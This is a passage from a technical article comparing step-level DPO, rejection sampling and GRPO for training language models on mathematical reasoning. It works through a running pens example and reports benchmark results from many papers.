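The resulting weights vary little between steps. With γ = 0.5, as in the experiments, no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same trace. If the scorer gave C's two steps 0.53 and 0, the sound first step would still take 43% of the downward push. The method raised scores on four models by 1.5 to 2.4 points on MATH and 1.0 to 3.7 on GSM8K. Much of this gain may come from two other changes. The scorer also selects which traces to pair, and the weights in each trace sum to one, which stops longer traces from getting a larger total push. But accuracy fell when γ was much higher or lower, so the weighting probably helps somewhat.

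### Finding the first pit

A model may recover from its first error, so that error isn't always the step that ruins a solution. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, judged each step by how often the model reached the correct answer when continuing from it. They took eight wrong traces per problem, sampled completions from the end of each step, and checked the answers. The "first pit" is the first step at which the chance of success is lowest.

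They scored each step by the chance that at least one of five completions from that point succeeds. On the pens problem, that chance is 0.995 at the start, 0.978 after "4 groups" and zero after the addition, so the sound opening gets almost no blame. With single completions, the figures would be 0.65, 0.53 and zero. The method needs no labels from people or a stronger model, but it needs at least 30 completions for a six-step trace and 240 for eight such traces.

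A step's advantage is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable pairs has the same solution as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximises the average over the old model's traces of

Σ log π(step) × e^(advantage/β)

The pairs must share an opening sampled from the SFT model, and the preference between the two next steps must follow their advantages. With single completions and β = 0.5, multiplying has an advantage of 0.47 and a weight of 2.5, while adding has an advantage of −0.53 and a weight of 0.34. The probability of multiplying after "4 groups" rises from 53% to 89%. Each step has its own weight here, whereas rejection sampling gives every step of a trace the same weight, either one or zero. *GPO* (2025), a later paper on learning from critical steps, gives a very similar theorem.

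The algorithm in most of their experiments only approximates this. The preferred response is a complete correct solution, and the rejected one is a wrong trace cut off after its first pit. The cut keeps training from penalising the steps after the pit, but the two responses needn't share an opening, so a pair made from B and C would still lower the probability of the grouping step.

Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate new problems and solutions resembling those in GSM8K and MATH. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on increasing amounts of this data. Test error fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of training problems.

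Training on the SFT model's own correct solutions, up to four per problem, worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. The variety of solutions explains only part of this, because training on even one of the SFT model's solutions per problem beat training on the stronger models' solutions by more than a point. The base model assigned the SFT model's solutions a higher probability, which probably made them easier to learn without memorising.

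Per-step DPO matched SFT on eight times as many problems. The multiplier is large mainly because additional SFT data helped so little. Under the fitted curves, eight times the SFT data reduces errors by only 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Whole-trace DPO with arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions didn't improve on SFT, even with β tuned. Only per-step DPO raised the measured average chance of success after every step. This is a much stronger test of the token-level theory than the one with altered summaries, and here whole-trace training failed to assign credit usefully. But Pang and colleagues did improve models with whole-trace pairs after adding an NLL term.

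For the paper's other main result, Setlur and colleagues trained only on self-generated correct solutions. When they increased the number of solutions from 10,000 to 50,000 for the same problems, the benefit levelled off, and on GSM8K the test error eventually rose. They attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't prevent a right answer. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200, but doesn't use this result, then computes 100 / 2 = 50 and finishes correctly. SFT reinforces the doubling and teaches the model to follow it with a valid step. On a new problem, the model may double the price and continue with the wrong number.

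To test this, they inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. Training on these solutions made the model perform worse than the SFT model that generated them and write more such steps. Per-step DPO then improved its accuracy by more than 6%. Treating suspicious steps in correct solutions as rejected examples lowered the error on MATH further at every data size.

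This works only if the completions expose the bad step. On the pens problem, the lucky opening "12 − 4" always leads to the right answer, so its measured chance of success is 1, compared with 0.53 for the sound grouping step. Comparing the two openings by single completions would favour the lucky one. Setlur and colleagues describe how such a mistake can reinforce itself. Training makes the spurious step more common, the model gets better at finishing from it, and the step's estimated advantage rises. In a toy task about finding paths through a graph, per-step DPO helped models taken from early in SFT but did not help one that had already memorised its training data.

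### Searching for the deciding token

A step can contain dozens of tokens, only one of which decides the outcome. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the developers built pairs of single tokens by a method they call pivotal token search. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Estimate the chance of success at both ends of a solution by sampling completions and checking their answers.
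2. If the change exceeds a threshold, split the solution in two and test each half.
3. Keep splitting the parts with large changes until single tokens remain.
4. Pair a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it, both following the same text.

With a threshold of 0.2, the search on trace A starts with a rise of 0.35, from 0.65 to 1. The change over the opening is only 0.12, so the search drops the opening. The rest of the trace contains a rise of 0.47, which the search narrows down to the multiplication sign. The resulting pair prefers "×" to "+" after "12 pens make 4 groups; 4".

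For a 1,000-token solution with one deciding token, the search has to test about a dozen positions instead of 1,000. Each test still needs many completions. The report's illustration, a solution to one MATH problem, used 529 completions per token. The developers ran the search only on problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because deciding tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones.

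The illustrated solution reaches the right answer, but along the way the model picks a token with probability 0.12 that sharply lowers its chance of success. Whole-trace DPO would wrongly raise that token's probability, and by a large amount because the token was improbable.

The search produced about 250,000 pairs, mostly from multiple-choice questions and mathematics. DPO on these pairs raised MATH from 77.1% to 80.5% and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3% to 53.6%. DPO on about 850,000 whole-response pairs labelled by GPT-4o reached only 77.6% and 52.4%. Using both datasets in turn gave 80.4% and 56.1%. This is probably the best practical result for fine-grained pairs in mathematics, although the two datasets also differed in their prompts and labels. Instruction following again got worse: IFEval fell from 66.2% to 63.0% in every version.

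Many of the deciding tokens are not mistakes. In one of the report's examples, the model can clear fractions from an equation in two equally valid ways, but it is more reliable with one. The preference steers the model towards the method it handles better, which improves accuracy but doesn't distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

Tree search produces preference pairs by branching at many steps and estimating the value of each branch. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one version, MCTS-DPO, which pairs high-value branches with low-value ones. The model evaluates its own steps, which avoids annotation but relies on the model's judgement. *TPO* (2024) trains on ranked lists from the whole tree rather than on pairs. *CPL* (2024) adds estimated advantages to the DPO loss and argues that methods based on the first error explore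 too few possible solutions.

Testing individual steps requires a lot of sampling. With eight continuations per step, testing every step of 32 eight-step solutions would take 2,048 completions per problem, although branches can share some of that work. The gains from step-level preferences vary. *GPO* reports that its critical-step version of DPO beat ordinary DPO in all seven comparisons, by 1 to 7 points.

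### Traces that contain their own corrections

Most of these experiments used short solutions that reach an answer without backtracking. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and often make an error, notice it and go back. Olmo 3 showed that whole-trace pairs can work at that length, so step-level methods are worth the extra work only if they give better results.

Step-DPO is poorly suited to reasoning traces in which the model corrects its own mistakes. It starts from wrong final answers and uses the first error as the rejected step, but the model may have corrected that error and failed much later. Measuring the chance of success after each step is more suitable. If the model catches and recovers from a mistaken addition 90% of the time, its chance of success after the mistake is 0.9 rather than zero. The largest drop comes where the model fails to catch the mistake, which is arguably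 the right place to train.

Pivotal token search can miss an error that is later corrected. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and then recovers to 0.6. If the search tests only the two ends of that stretch, it finds no change and discards both the error and the correction. According to the Phi-4 report, the search is guaranteed to find every deciding token only when the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction. Testing every step avoids the problem but takes a lot of compute. For a 5,000-token trace with 100 steps, sampling eight continuations per step, each half as long as the trace on average, would generate two million tokens.

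The pipelines also need a rule for what counts as a step. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3 to split long DeepSeek-R1 traces into steps and label each one, then runs Step-DPO in rounds with fresh data. For shorter solutions, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds errors with a process reward model, trained on eight completions per step, instead of GPT-4.

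*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trains the correction directly. After an ordinary Step-DPO stage, its method puts the wrong step into the prompt. The preferred continuation flags the error and gives the right step, while the rejected one carries on from the mistake. On the pens problem, the prompt would end with "4 + 2 = 6", and the preferred continuation would say that this is wrong and multiply instead. Because the addition is part of the prompt, the loss doesn't make it more likely.

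The second stage uses only 8,416 pairs, built from the existing Step-DPO data. Averaged over four benchmarks, it beat Step-DPO on all seven models, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. The gains over the original model were smallest for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at 0.6 and 0.5 points, and the paper suggests that newer models already correct themselves more often. Every prompt in this stage contains an error, so the training never penalises the model for flagging a correct step.

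Models can also reconsider too much in long traces. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to stay with a promising line of thought. They mark a switch wherever a step opens with a phrase such as "alternatively", or wherever the model is unusually uncertain on both sides of a step boundary. The model then writes a new continuation from the thought before the switch, while the sampler suppresses words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the new continuation reaches the right answer, it becomes the preferred response and the original continuation becomes the rejected one. They use a SimPO-style loss because the two can differ greatly in length.

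On four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this cut the average number of tokens by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The training problems were all mathematical, but accuracy on programming problems also rose, by 3 to 11 points. Some of that gain may come from fewer traces hitting the token limit before they reach an answer.

The method targets the right kind of trace, but its labels are crude. It labels a thought promising if one continuation succeeds, even if most would fail. The rejected text may include a useful check, and the preferred text never contains the suppressed words. The model could therefore learn to reconsider its reasoning less often, even when it has made a mistake.

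## How does the update differ from reinforcement learning with a verifier?

If the four traces from the pens problem are equally long and come from the current model, GRPO and DPO on all the right–wrong pairs make first updates that differ only in size. GRPO then samples new traces, while DPO keeps training on the old ones. RFT does not use the wrong trace, even in its first update. Over a long training run, these differences affect how reliably a model finds an answer and how many different solutions it can still produce.

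### From the policy gradient to GRPO

Reinforcement learning with a verifier tries to raise the average reward. When the marks are 1 and 0, the average reward on a problem is the pass rate Z, the sum of π(y) r(y) over all responses. A small change in a probability equals that probability times the change in its logarithm, so

∇Z = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

This is the policy gradient. The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling traces, multiplying the gradient of each trace's log-probability by its reward, and averaging the results. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that does this. The formula assumes that the traces come from the current policy, so reinforcement learning keeps sampling new ones as the policy changes.

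The estimate is noisy, and developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from every reward. This doesn't change the average, because probabilities always sum to one and the mean of ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples is therefore zero. The reward minus the baseline is the response's advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict the baseline. GRPO avoids the second model by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's:

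Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the four traces are one sampled group, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A, B and D each get an advantage of +0.577 and C gets −1.732. If a group's responses are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. With four samples, this happens 19% of the time on the pens problem and 81% of the time on a problem with a 5% pass rate. *RePO* (2025) tries to remedy this by reusing older responses.

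The full objective, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives it, averages the following quantity over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the trace, and D penalises distance from a reference model. Every token in a response gets the same advantage A. The clip matters when developers make several updates on one batch of traces. With ε = 0.2, trace A stops raising the probability of multiplication after "4 groups" once it has gone from 53% to 64%, and trace C stops lowering the probability of addition once it has gone from 47% to 37%. The limits for the next batch are relative to the new probabilities, so clipping slows changes to the policy but doesn't keep it near its starting point. A rare token could still become about six times as likely over ten batches.

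### The same four traces under three methods

DPO trains on all three pairs, with β = 0.1 and the sampling model as the reference. Each pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.05. C appears in all three pairs and A, B and D appear in one each, so the update pushes C three times as hard as each of the others. GRPO's advantages are in the same proportion.

| | RFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
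| First push on A, B and D | +1 each | +0.05 each | +0.577 each |
| First push on C | 0 | −0.15 | −1.732 |
| Who writes the traces | usually the model itself | any model or person | the current policy |
| When new traces arrive | once per round | never, or once per round | after one or a few updates |
| How the weight changes | it doesn't | shrinks as the margin grows | follows the pass rate in each new group |
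| What limits the change | learning rate and number of passes | shrinking weight, relative to a fixed reference model | clipping, sometimes with a KL penalty |

The proportions in the first two rows are comparable across columns, but the sizes aren't, because developers choose a different learning rate for each method.

After the first update, DPO and GRPO weight their training examples differently. Once every DPO margin has reached 2, each pair's weight is about a quarter of its initial value, whether or not the model still makes the mistake when it writes its own solutions. GRPO recalculates the weights for each new group of traces and gives rarer outcomes larger weights, whether they are right or wrong. If 19 of 20 new traces are right, each right one gets +0.23 and the wrong one gets −4.36. If only one of the 20 is right, it gets +4.36.

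Length also affects the comparison. Because GRPO averages over tokens, each token of an 8,000-token wrong trace gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 2,000-token one. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example then become +0.25 and −0.75, still in a ratio of one to three.

### GRPO as a sum over pairs

The match between GRPO and DPO in the example holds for any group with 1-or-0 rewards. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove that, without clipping, GRPO's gradient on a group with m right and n wrong responses is

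(√(mn) / K) × average over all right–wrong pairs of [∇log π(right) − ∇log π(wrong)]

where K = m + n. The proof takes only a few lines. Each right response has an advantage of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Adding up the right responses and dividing by K gives √(mn)/K times their average gradient, and the wrong responses give the same multiple of theirs with a minus sign. For the four traces, √3/4 is 0.433. The bracket is the one in DPO's gradient, where its weight is β times the implied probability that the wrong response wins.

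The condition about clipping is mild. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that if developers make only one update per batch, the ratio ρ is still 1 when they compute the gradient, so the clip has no effect. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a pairwise form that keeps the clipping, which puts an upper limit on the right response's ratio and a lower limit on the wrong response's.

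The theorem doesn't fully support Truong and colleagues' conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's direction with less compute. Both gradients are sums over the same pairs, but they can point in different directions if their weights differ, and DPO's weights soon vary from pair to pair. The theorem also compares the gradients on one group of fresh samples, which ordinary DPO doesn't have. In the paper's experiments with tool-using models, DPO on whole trajectories trailed a GRPO-based method by 8 to 16 points on four benchmarks. Adding comparisons between individual steps put Truong and colleagues' method ahead of the GRPO-based one on three of the four, and giving hard pairs more weight put it ahead on all four.

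The pairwise view predicts that GRPO shouldn't need large groups. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, cut the group to two responses. Such a group contributes to the update only when one response is right and the other wrong, and their advantages are then +1 and −1, like a preference pair. They report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time.

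With two samples, the division by the standard deviation also loses its effect. A mixed pair turns up with probability 2Z(1 − Z), and working out the average shows that the expected update is exactly ∇Z, the plain policy gradient. With large groups it is ∇Z divided by √(Z(1 − Z)). This agrees with a result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), which identifies the function of the pass rate that each method climbs. REINFORCE climbs Z itself, rejection sampling climbs something close to log Z, and GRPO something close to arcsin √Z. For rejection sampling, this assumes that each problem's surviving traces have the same total weight. The slopes of these functions show how much each method multiplies ∇Z on an individual problem:

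| Pass rate | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 65% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

On a single problem, all three updates point in the same direction on average when the traces are sampled from the current model. They differ in how much weight they give each problem. Rejection sampling with equal weights favours hard problems most strongly, provided it finds a correct trace for them, and GRPO gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest problems.

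### When online and offline training should agree

A more general argument for equivalence starts from a fixed set of preference pairs. Offline training fits the policy to the pairs directly, as DPO does. Online training first fits a reward model to the pairs, then samples new responses from the policy and trains on the reward model's scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods arrive at the same policy, regardless of the number of pairs or what they cover.

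The proof assumes that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, that both optimisations are exact, and that, when there is a reference model, the ideal policy is one that the model can represent. As in the derivation of DPO, every policy is the best one for the reward that its own log-probabilities define. Finding the best-fitting reward and then the best policy for it therefore gives the same result as finding the best-fitting policy directly. The new samples add no information because their labels come from a reward model trained only on the original pairs.

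This last point doesn't hold for a verifier, because a program that checks answers wasn't trained on the pairs, so every new trace it marks adds a label that wasn't in the data. If a model starts making a new kind of mistake halfway through training, the verifier can mark it wrong, whereas an offline dataset may contain no example of it. Swamy and colleagues say that their argument also covers reward models learned from right-or-wrong marks, but using such a model is different from running the verifier itself throughout training. For mathematics and code, the extra labels alone would be a good reason to expect online training to do better.

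Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline training on Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts, meeting the theorem's conditions as closely as they could. The reward model had the same architecture, starting checkpoint and training pairs as the offline policy. Both methods used the DPO loss with identical settings. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the reward model's highest-ranked summary with its lowest-ranked one. With the same number of updates, online training still won clearly when GPT-4o judged the summaries. In a further test, they varied the amount of preference data, and the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points.

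They then tested several explanations:

- Staying closer to the reference model can't account for the whole gap, because both versions used the same regulariser.
- If redundant samples simply made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit from more varied data than policies can use. Yet online training still improved the offline policy when all the original pairs came from a single SFT model.
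- Reward models did rank new responses better than policies did. They also did better on held-out pairs of the original kind, so this needs an explanation of its own.

The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a policy that serves as its own reward model has to learn a more complex function that values every possible next token along the way. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will be more accurate than the policy on the same data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies. On this explanation, the two kinds of model can express the same rewards in principle, but ordinary training on limited data doesn't learn those rewards equally easily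 in both.

If this account is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and online training added about 1 point to the win rate. In the second, the reward was a summary's word overlap with a human-written one, so a perfect judge would have to know the human summary and could simply write it out. Online training added nothing in this case. The first test is weaker evidence because two words may leave little room for improvement. The second did leave some room, since another pass of offline training still raised the score slightly.

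The evidence comes from fairly small models writing short summaries, and Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation only as the one with the least evidence against it. The explanation probably carries over to mathematics, where checking a final answer is far easier than finding it and nobody has to learn the verifier from data.

How fresh the samples are is a matter of degree. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao et al. reinterpret the GRPO family as methods that can also learn from responses the current policy didn't generate, provided that developers restrain the updates and choose the data carefully.

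### Training on only the right or only the wrong traces

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the reward into two parts and trains on each separately to measure how much wrong responses contribute. Correct-only training reinforces right responses and ignores the rest, while incorrect-only training penalises wrong responses without reinforcing right ones. Both sample from the current policy, so correct-only training resembles rejection sampling with a new round for every batch.

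They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight responses per problem in each batch. For the first model they then drew 256 responses to every test problem. The table gives its pass@k in percent:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
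| correct-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| incorrect-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |

Correct-only training improved the model's accuracy with one attempt but reduced it with many. Zhu and colleagues put the crossing point at about k = 8 attempts. It came by k = 4 on MATH, by k = 8 on AMC23 (another set of competition problems), and by k = 16 on AIME. The AIME gap at k = 256 is only one problem out of 30, which is weak evidence. The 5.7-point drop on MATH is much more convincing.

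Training only on incorrect answers raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO. It also kept the untrained model's pass@256 on MATH and AMC23. Output entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, stayed close to its original level. It dropped quickly when the model trained only on correct answers, and GRPO and PPO fell in between.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off to see whether training would bring out an ability the model was known to have. Incorrect-only training raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, compared with 94.5% for the model before this training with thinking switched on. Correct-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

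The difference in how the two halves behave is surprising, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, so raising the first by a point lowers the second by a point. With unlimited fresh samples, both kinds of training would have the same gradient. The difference must therefore come from using a few samples at a time and making several updates on each batch.

The gradient on a single sampled trace shows how this can happen. It acts on the scores that the softmax turns into next-token probabilities. Let π_s be the probability of the token that the trace contains and π_v that of any other token. Up to a common factor, a right trace changes the scores by

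sampled token: +(1 − π_s)

every other token: −π_v

A wrong trace makes the same changes with the signs reversed.

In the pens problem, suppose each opening is one token. The model opens with grouping 75% of the time, the unit price 15% and the subtraction 10%. When it samples trace A, the score for grouping rises by 0.25, while the unit price falls by 0.15 and the subtraction by 0.10. The unit price also leads to a right answer, but the update lowers its score because trace A didn't use it. When the model samples trace C, grouping falls by 0.25, the unit price rises by 0.15 and the subtraction by 0.10. The score for adding after "4 groups" also falls by 0.53, and the score for multiplying rises by the same amount. Penalising a wrong trace therefore spreads probability over the alternatives, with more going to those that were already more likely.

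The two kinds of training also stop at different times. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, all eight responses are correct in 92% of batches. Incorrect-only training then makes no update on the problem, and neither does GRPO, because every advantage is zero. Correct-only training reinforces all eight. These updates would cancel out over many batches if the policy were fixed, but each one changes the policy. If A happens to appear more often than usual in one batch, it becomes more likely to appear in the next.

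Training on incorrect responses alone can only redistribute probability among options that are already plausible under the model, and both test models were already strong in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the correct responses at a tenth of their normal weight. On MATH, this gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 76.6% at k = 1 and 96.7% at k = 256, both close to the best result at that k. They recommend it for models with strong prior knowledge, and it is unclear how well it would work on a weaker one.

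### Why repeated updates narrow the solutions

Repeated training on correct solutions can reduce their variety, even though one ideal round of rejection sampling preserves their relative probabilities. This is partly because samples are limited, but it can happen even with exact gradients.

Suppose each of the four traces has its own adjustable score. The policy gradient then raises the score of a right trace at a rate of π(y)(1 − Z). That is 0.14 for A, 0.053 for B and 0.035 for D, so the likeliest right trace gains most. Equal gains would have kept the ratios the same. Following this gradient in tiny steps until the model is right 98% of the time gives the third column here:

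| Trace | Before | Policy gradient, 98% right | Conditioning, 98% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.827 | 0.603 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.096 | 0.226 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.151 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Trace B is correct, but it ends up less likely than before training. GRPO with large groups and rejection sampling with a fresh sample for every update would each follow the same path at a different speed.

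An ideal round of RFT avoids this because its training data are fixed. Its first steps also favour A, but A makes up 61.5% of the training examples, and if the model overshoots that share, SFT pushes it back. When developers refresh the data after every update, the share of A in the new samples rises as the model writes more of A, so training no longer pushes the model back towards 61.5%.

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a path through a tree in which some steps are common and others rare. It proves that REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty all eventually drive the probability of rare correct paths towards zero, even though each update uses the exact expected gradient. A common step has a higher probability than a rare one, and it also has a larger advantage because it works on more instances of a problem. The ratio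 of the rare step's probability to the common step's therefore falls at every update. The model then becomes unable, in practice, to solve problems that only a rare path can solve.

In their simulation, rare paths made up 27% of the correct ones before training and 2.4% after RAFT. With GRPO and a KL penalty, the share stayed at 26%. The penalty compares the policy with a fixed model, which provides the stationary target that repeated sampling lacks. Discarding traces that the model already produces easily had nearly the same effect. But both remedies left far more wrong paths than RAFT did. With RAFT, 98% of paths were correct, against 63% with the KL penalty and 67% with the discarding rule. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large models. Zhu and colleagues also note that developers often make the KL penalty very small or remove it in reasoning work.

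Limited sampling adds to the problem. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a model that trains to the exact KL-penalised optimum but is rewarded only for the right traces in its sample. If every right trace turns up, each gains in proportion to its original probability, so the mixture of right solutions doesn't change. They call this a reinforcement bias because the likely traces gain more in absolute terms. The mixture does change when the sample misses some right traces, because those traces get no reward, exactly like wrong ones, and are less likely to turn up in the next round. In the pens problem, four samples miss A 13% of the time, B 52% and D 66%.

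The loss of variety can also spread from one problem to another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained a Llama and a Qwen model with GRPO and counted how many training problems each had solved at least once. They compared this with the count from the same number of samples drawn from the untrained model. GRPO was ahead at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more. The trained model's answers also became less varied on the problems it had never solved during training. A problem with no right answers gives every response an advantage of zero, so this change must have come mainly from training on the other problems. This is a serious drawback because varied attempts at an unsolved problem might eventually produce a first right answer.

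Rejection sampling with large, infrequent rounds should suffer less from this narrowing than either online method, especially if each round restarts from the original model, as in ReST-EM. Removing near-duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, directly counters it. Within reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues add a bonus for answers the model has rarely given, or penalise repeated answers within a batch. For a right trace, Gai and colleagues subtract from the reward a multiple γ of the trace's log-probability under the original model, so rarer solutions get a higher reward. For a wrong trace, they add a log-probability term, which penalises rare mistakes more than common ones. They report better pass@1 and pass@k than ordinary GRPO on models of up to eight billion parameters.

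When γ is half the KL coefficient, A's share of the right answers in the ideal solution for the pens problem falls from 62% to 47%, and B's rises from 23% to 29%. The share of D, the lucky subtraction, rises from 15% to 24% because the verifier marks it right and the original model rarely wrote it.

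## Which method learns more from the same problems?

On one batch of fresh traces, DPO and GRPO push a model in the same direction, so any difference between them has to build up over a training run. Several research groups have compared the methods over whole runs, and GRPO beat rejection sampling wherever both ran on the same problems, by 0.2 to about 13 points. On mathematics, DPO kept up with GRPO when its pairs came from a recent copy of the model, but fell behind when all the pairs came from the starting model.

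### Rejection sampling with fresh traces

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. They tuned each algorithm's settings. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500 (500 of the MATH test problems), Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with 16 samples per problem at a temperature of 1.0.

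| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT here means the version with a verifier, which trains only on correct solutions. RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping. These matter because Xiong and colleagues make more than one update on each batch, so by the second update the solutions come from a slightly older version of the model.

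Using the ratio without the clip gave worse results than plain RAFT. The ratio multiplies each token's update, so a token that has already become more likely gets a larger update, which makes it more likely still, and without the clip nothing limits this feedback.

GRPO leads RAFT++ by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, too little to rank the two with confidence. Iterative DPO scored lowest on Qwen, but nearly all of the gap between it and RAFT comes from Minerva Math, where it scored 31.2% and RAFT scored 40.8%. It scored slightly higher than RAFT on OlympiadBench. Iterative DPO also ran on a different codebase, which may account for some of the difference.

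RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. It then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of RAFT++'s next-token probabilities fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, because a model that keeps writing the same solutions finds few new ones to learn from. Zhu and colleagues saw the same rapid fall in entropy when they trained only on correct responses.

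An experiment by Xiong and colleagues supports this explanation. They raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. On the Llama model, entropy stabilised and RAFT++ did better late in training. RAFT++ still trained only on correct answers, so at least part of its slowdown comes from how the update treats unlikely tokens.

### Skipping problems with no right sample

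GRPO beat plain REINFORCE by 2.4 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE one at a time on the Llama model and compared the training rewards.

This version of REINFORCE gives a right answer +1 and a wrong answer −1, with no baseline. If all four samples are wrong, it makes all four solutions less likely without showing the model what to write instead. This happens often with a weak model. At a pass rate of 13%, all four samples are wrong 57% of the time. If the model can't solve a problem at all, these updates would cancel out over enough samples, so they add only noise.

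Dropping problems whose samples were all wrong gave the largest improvement. Dropping those whose samples were all right did little for the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation added little more. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO does better mostly because it skips problems with no right sample. A version of REINFORCE that drops both kinds of problem scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, level with GRPO. RAFT also skips all-wrong problems, since they give it nothing to train on, which may be why it beat REINFORCE on Llama.

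The ablation shows that all-wrong groups hurt plain REINFORCE, but this doesn't fully explain why GRPO works. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, yet this change alone did not improve the reward. Dropping a problem may have an effect that setting its advantages to zero does not. For example, the loss then averages over fewer responses, so the remaining ones count for more.

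### Repeated DPO on verified pairs

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tested a single round of DPO in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem, randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each, and ran DPO on the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 63.0%.

On MATH-500 alone, the model's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, while pass@8 barely changed (87.8% before and 87.6% after). A majority vote over eight samples from the untrained model already reached 74.6%. One round of training therefore mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably.

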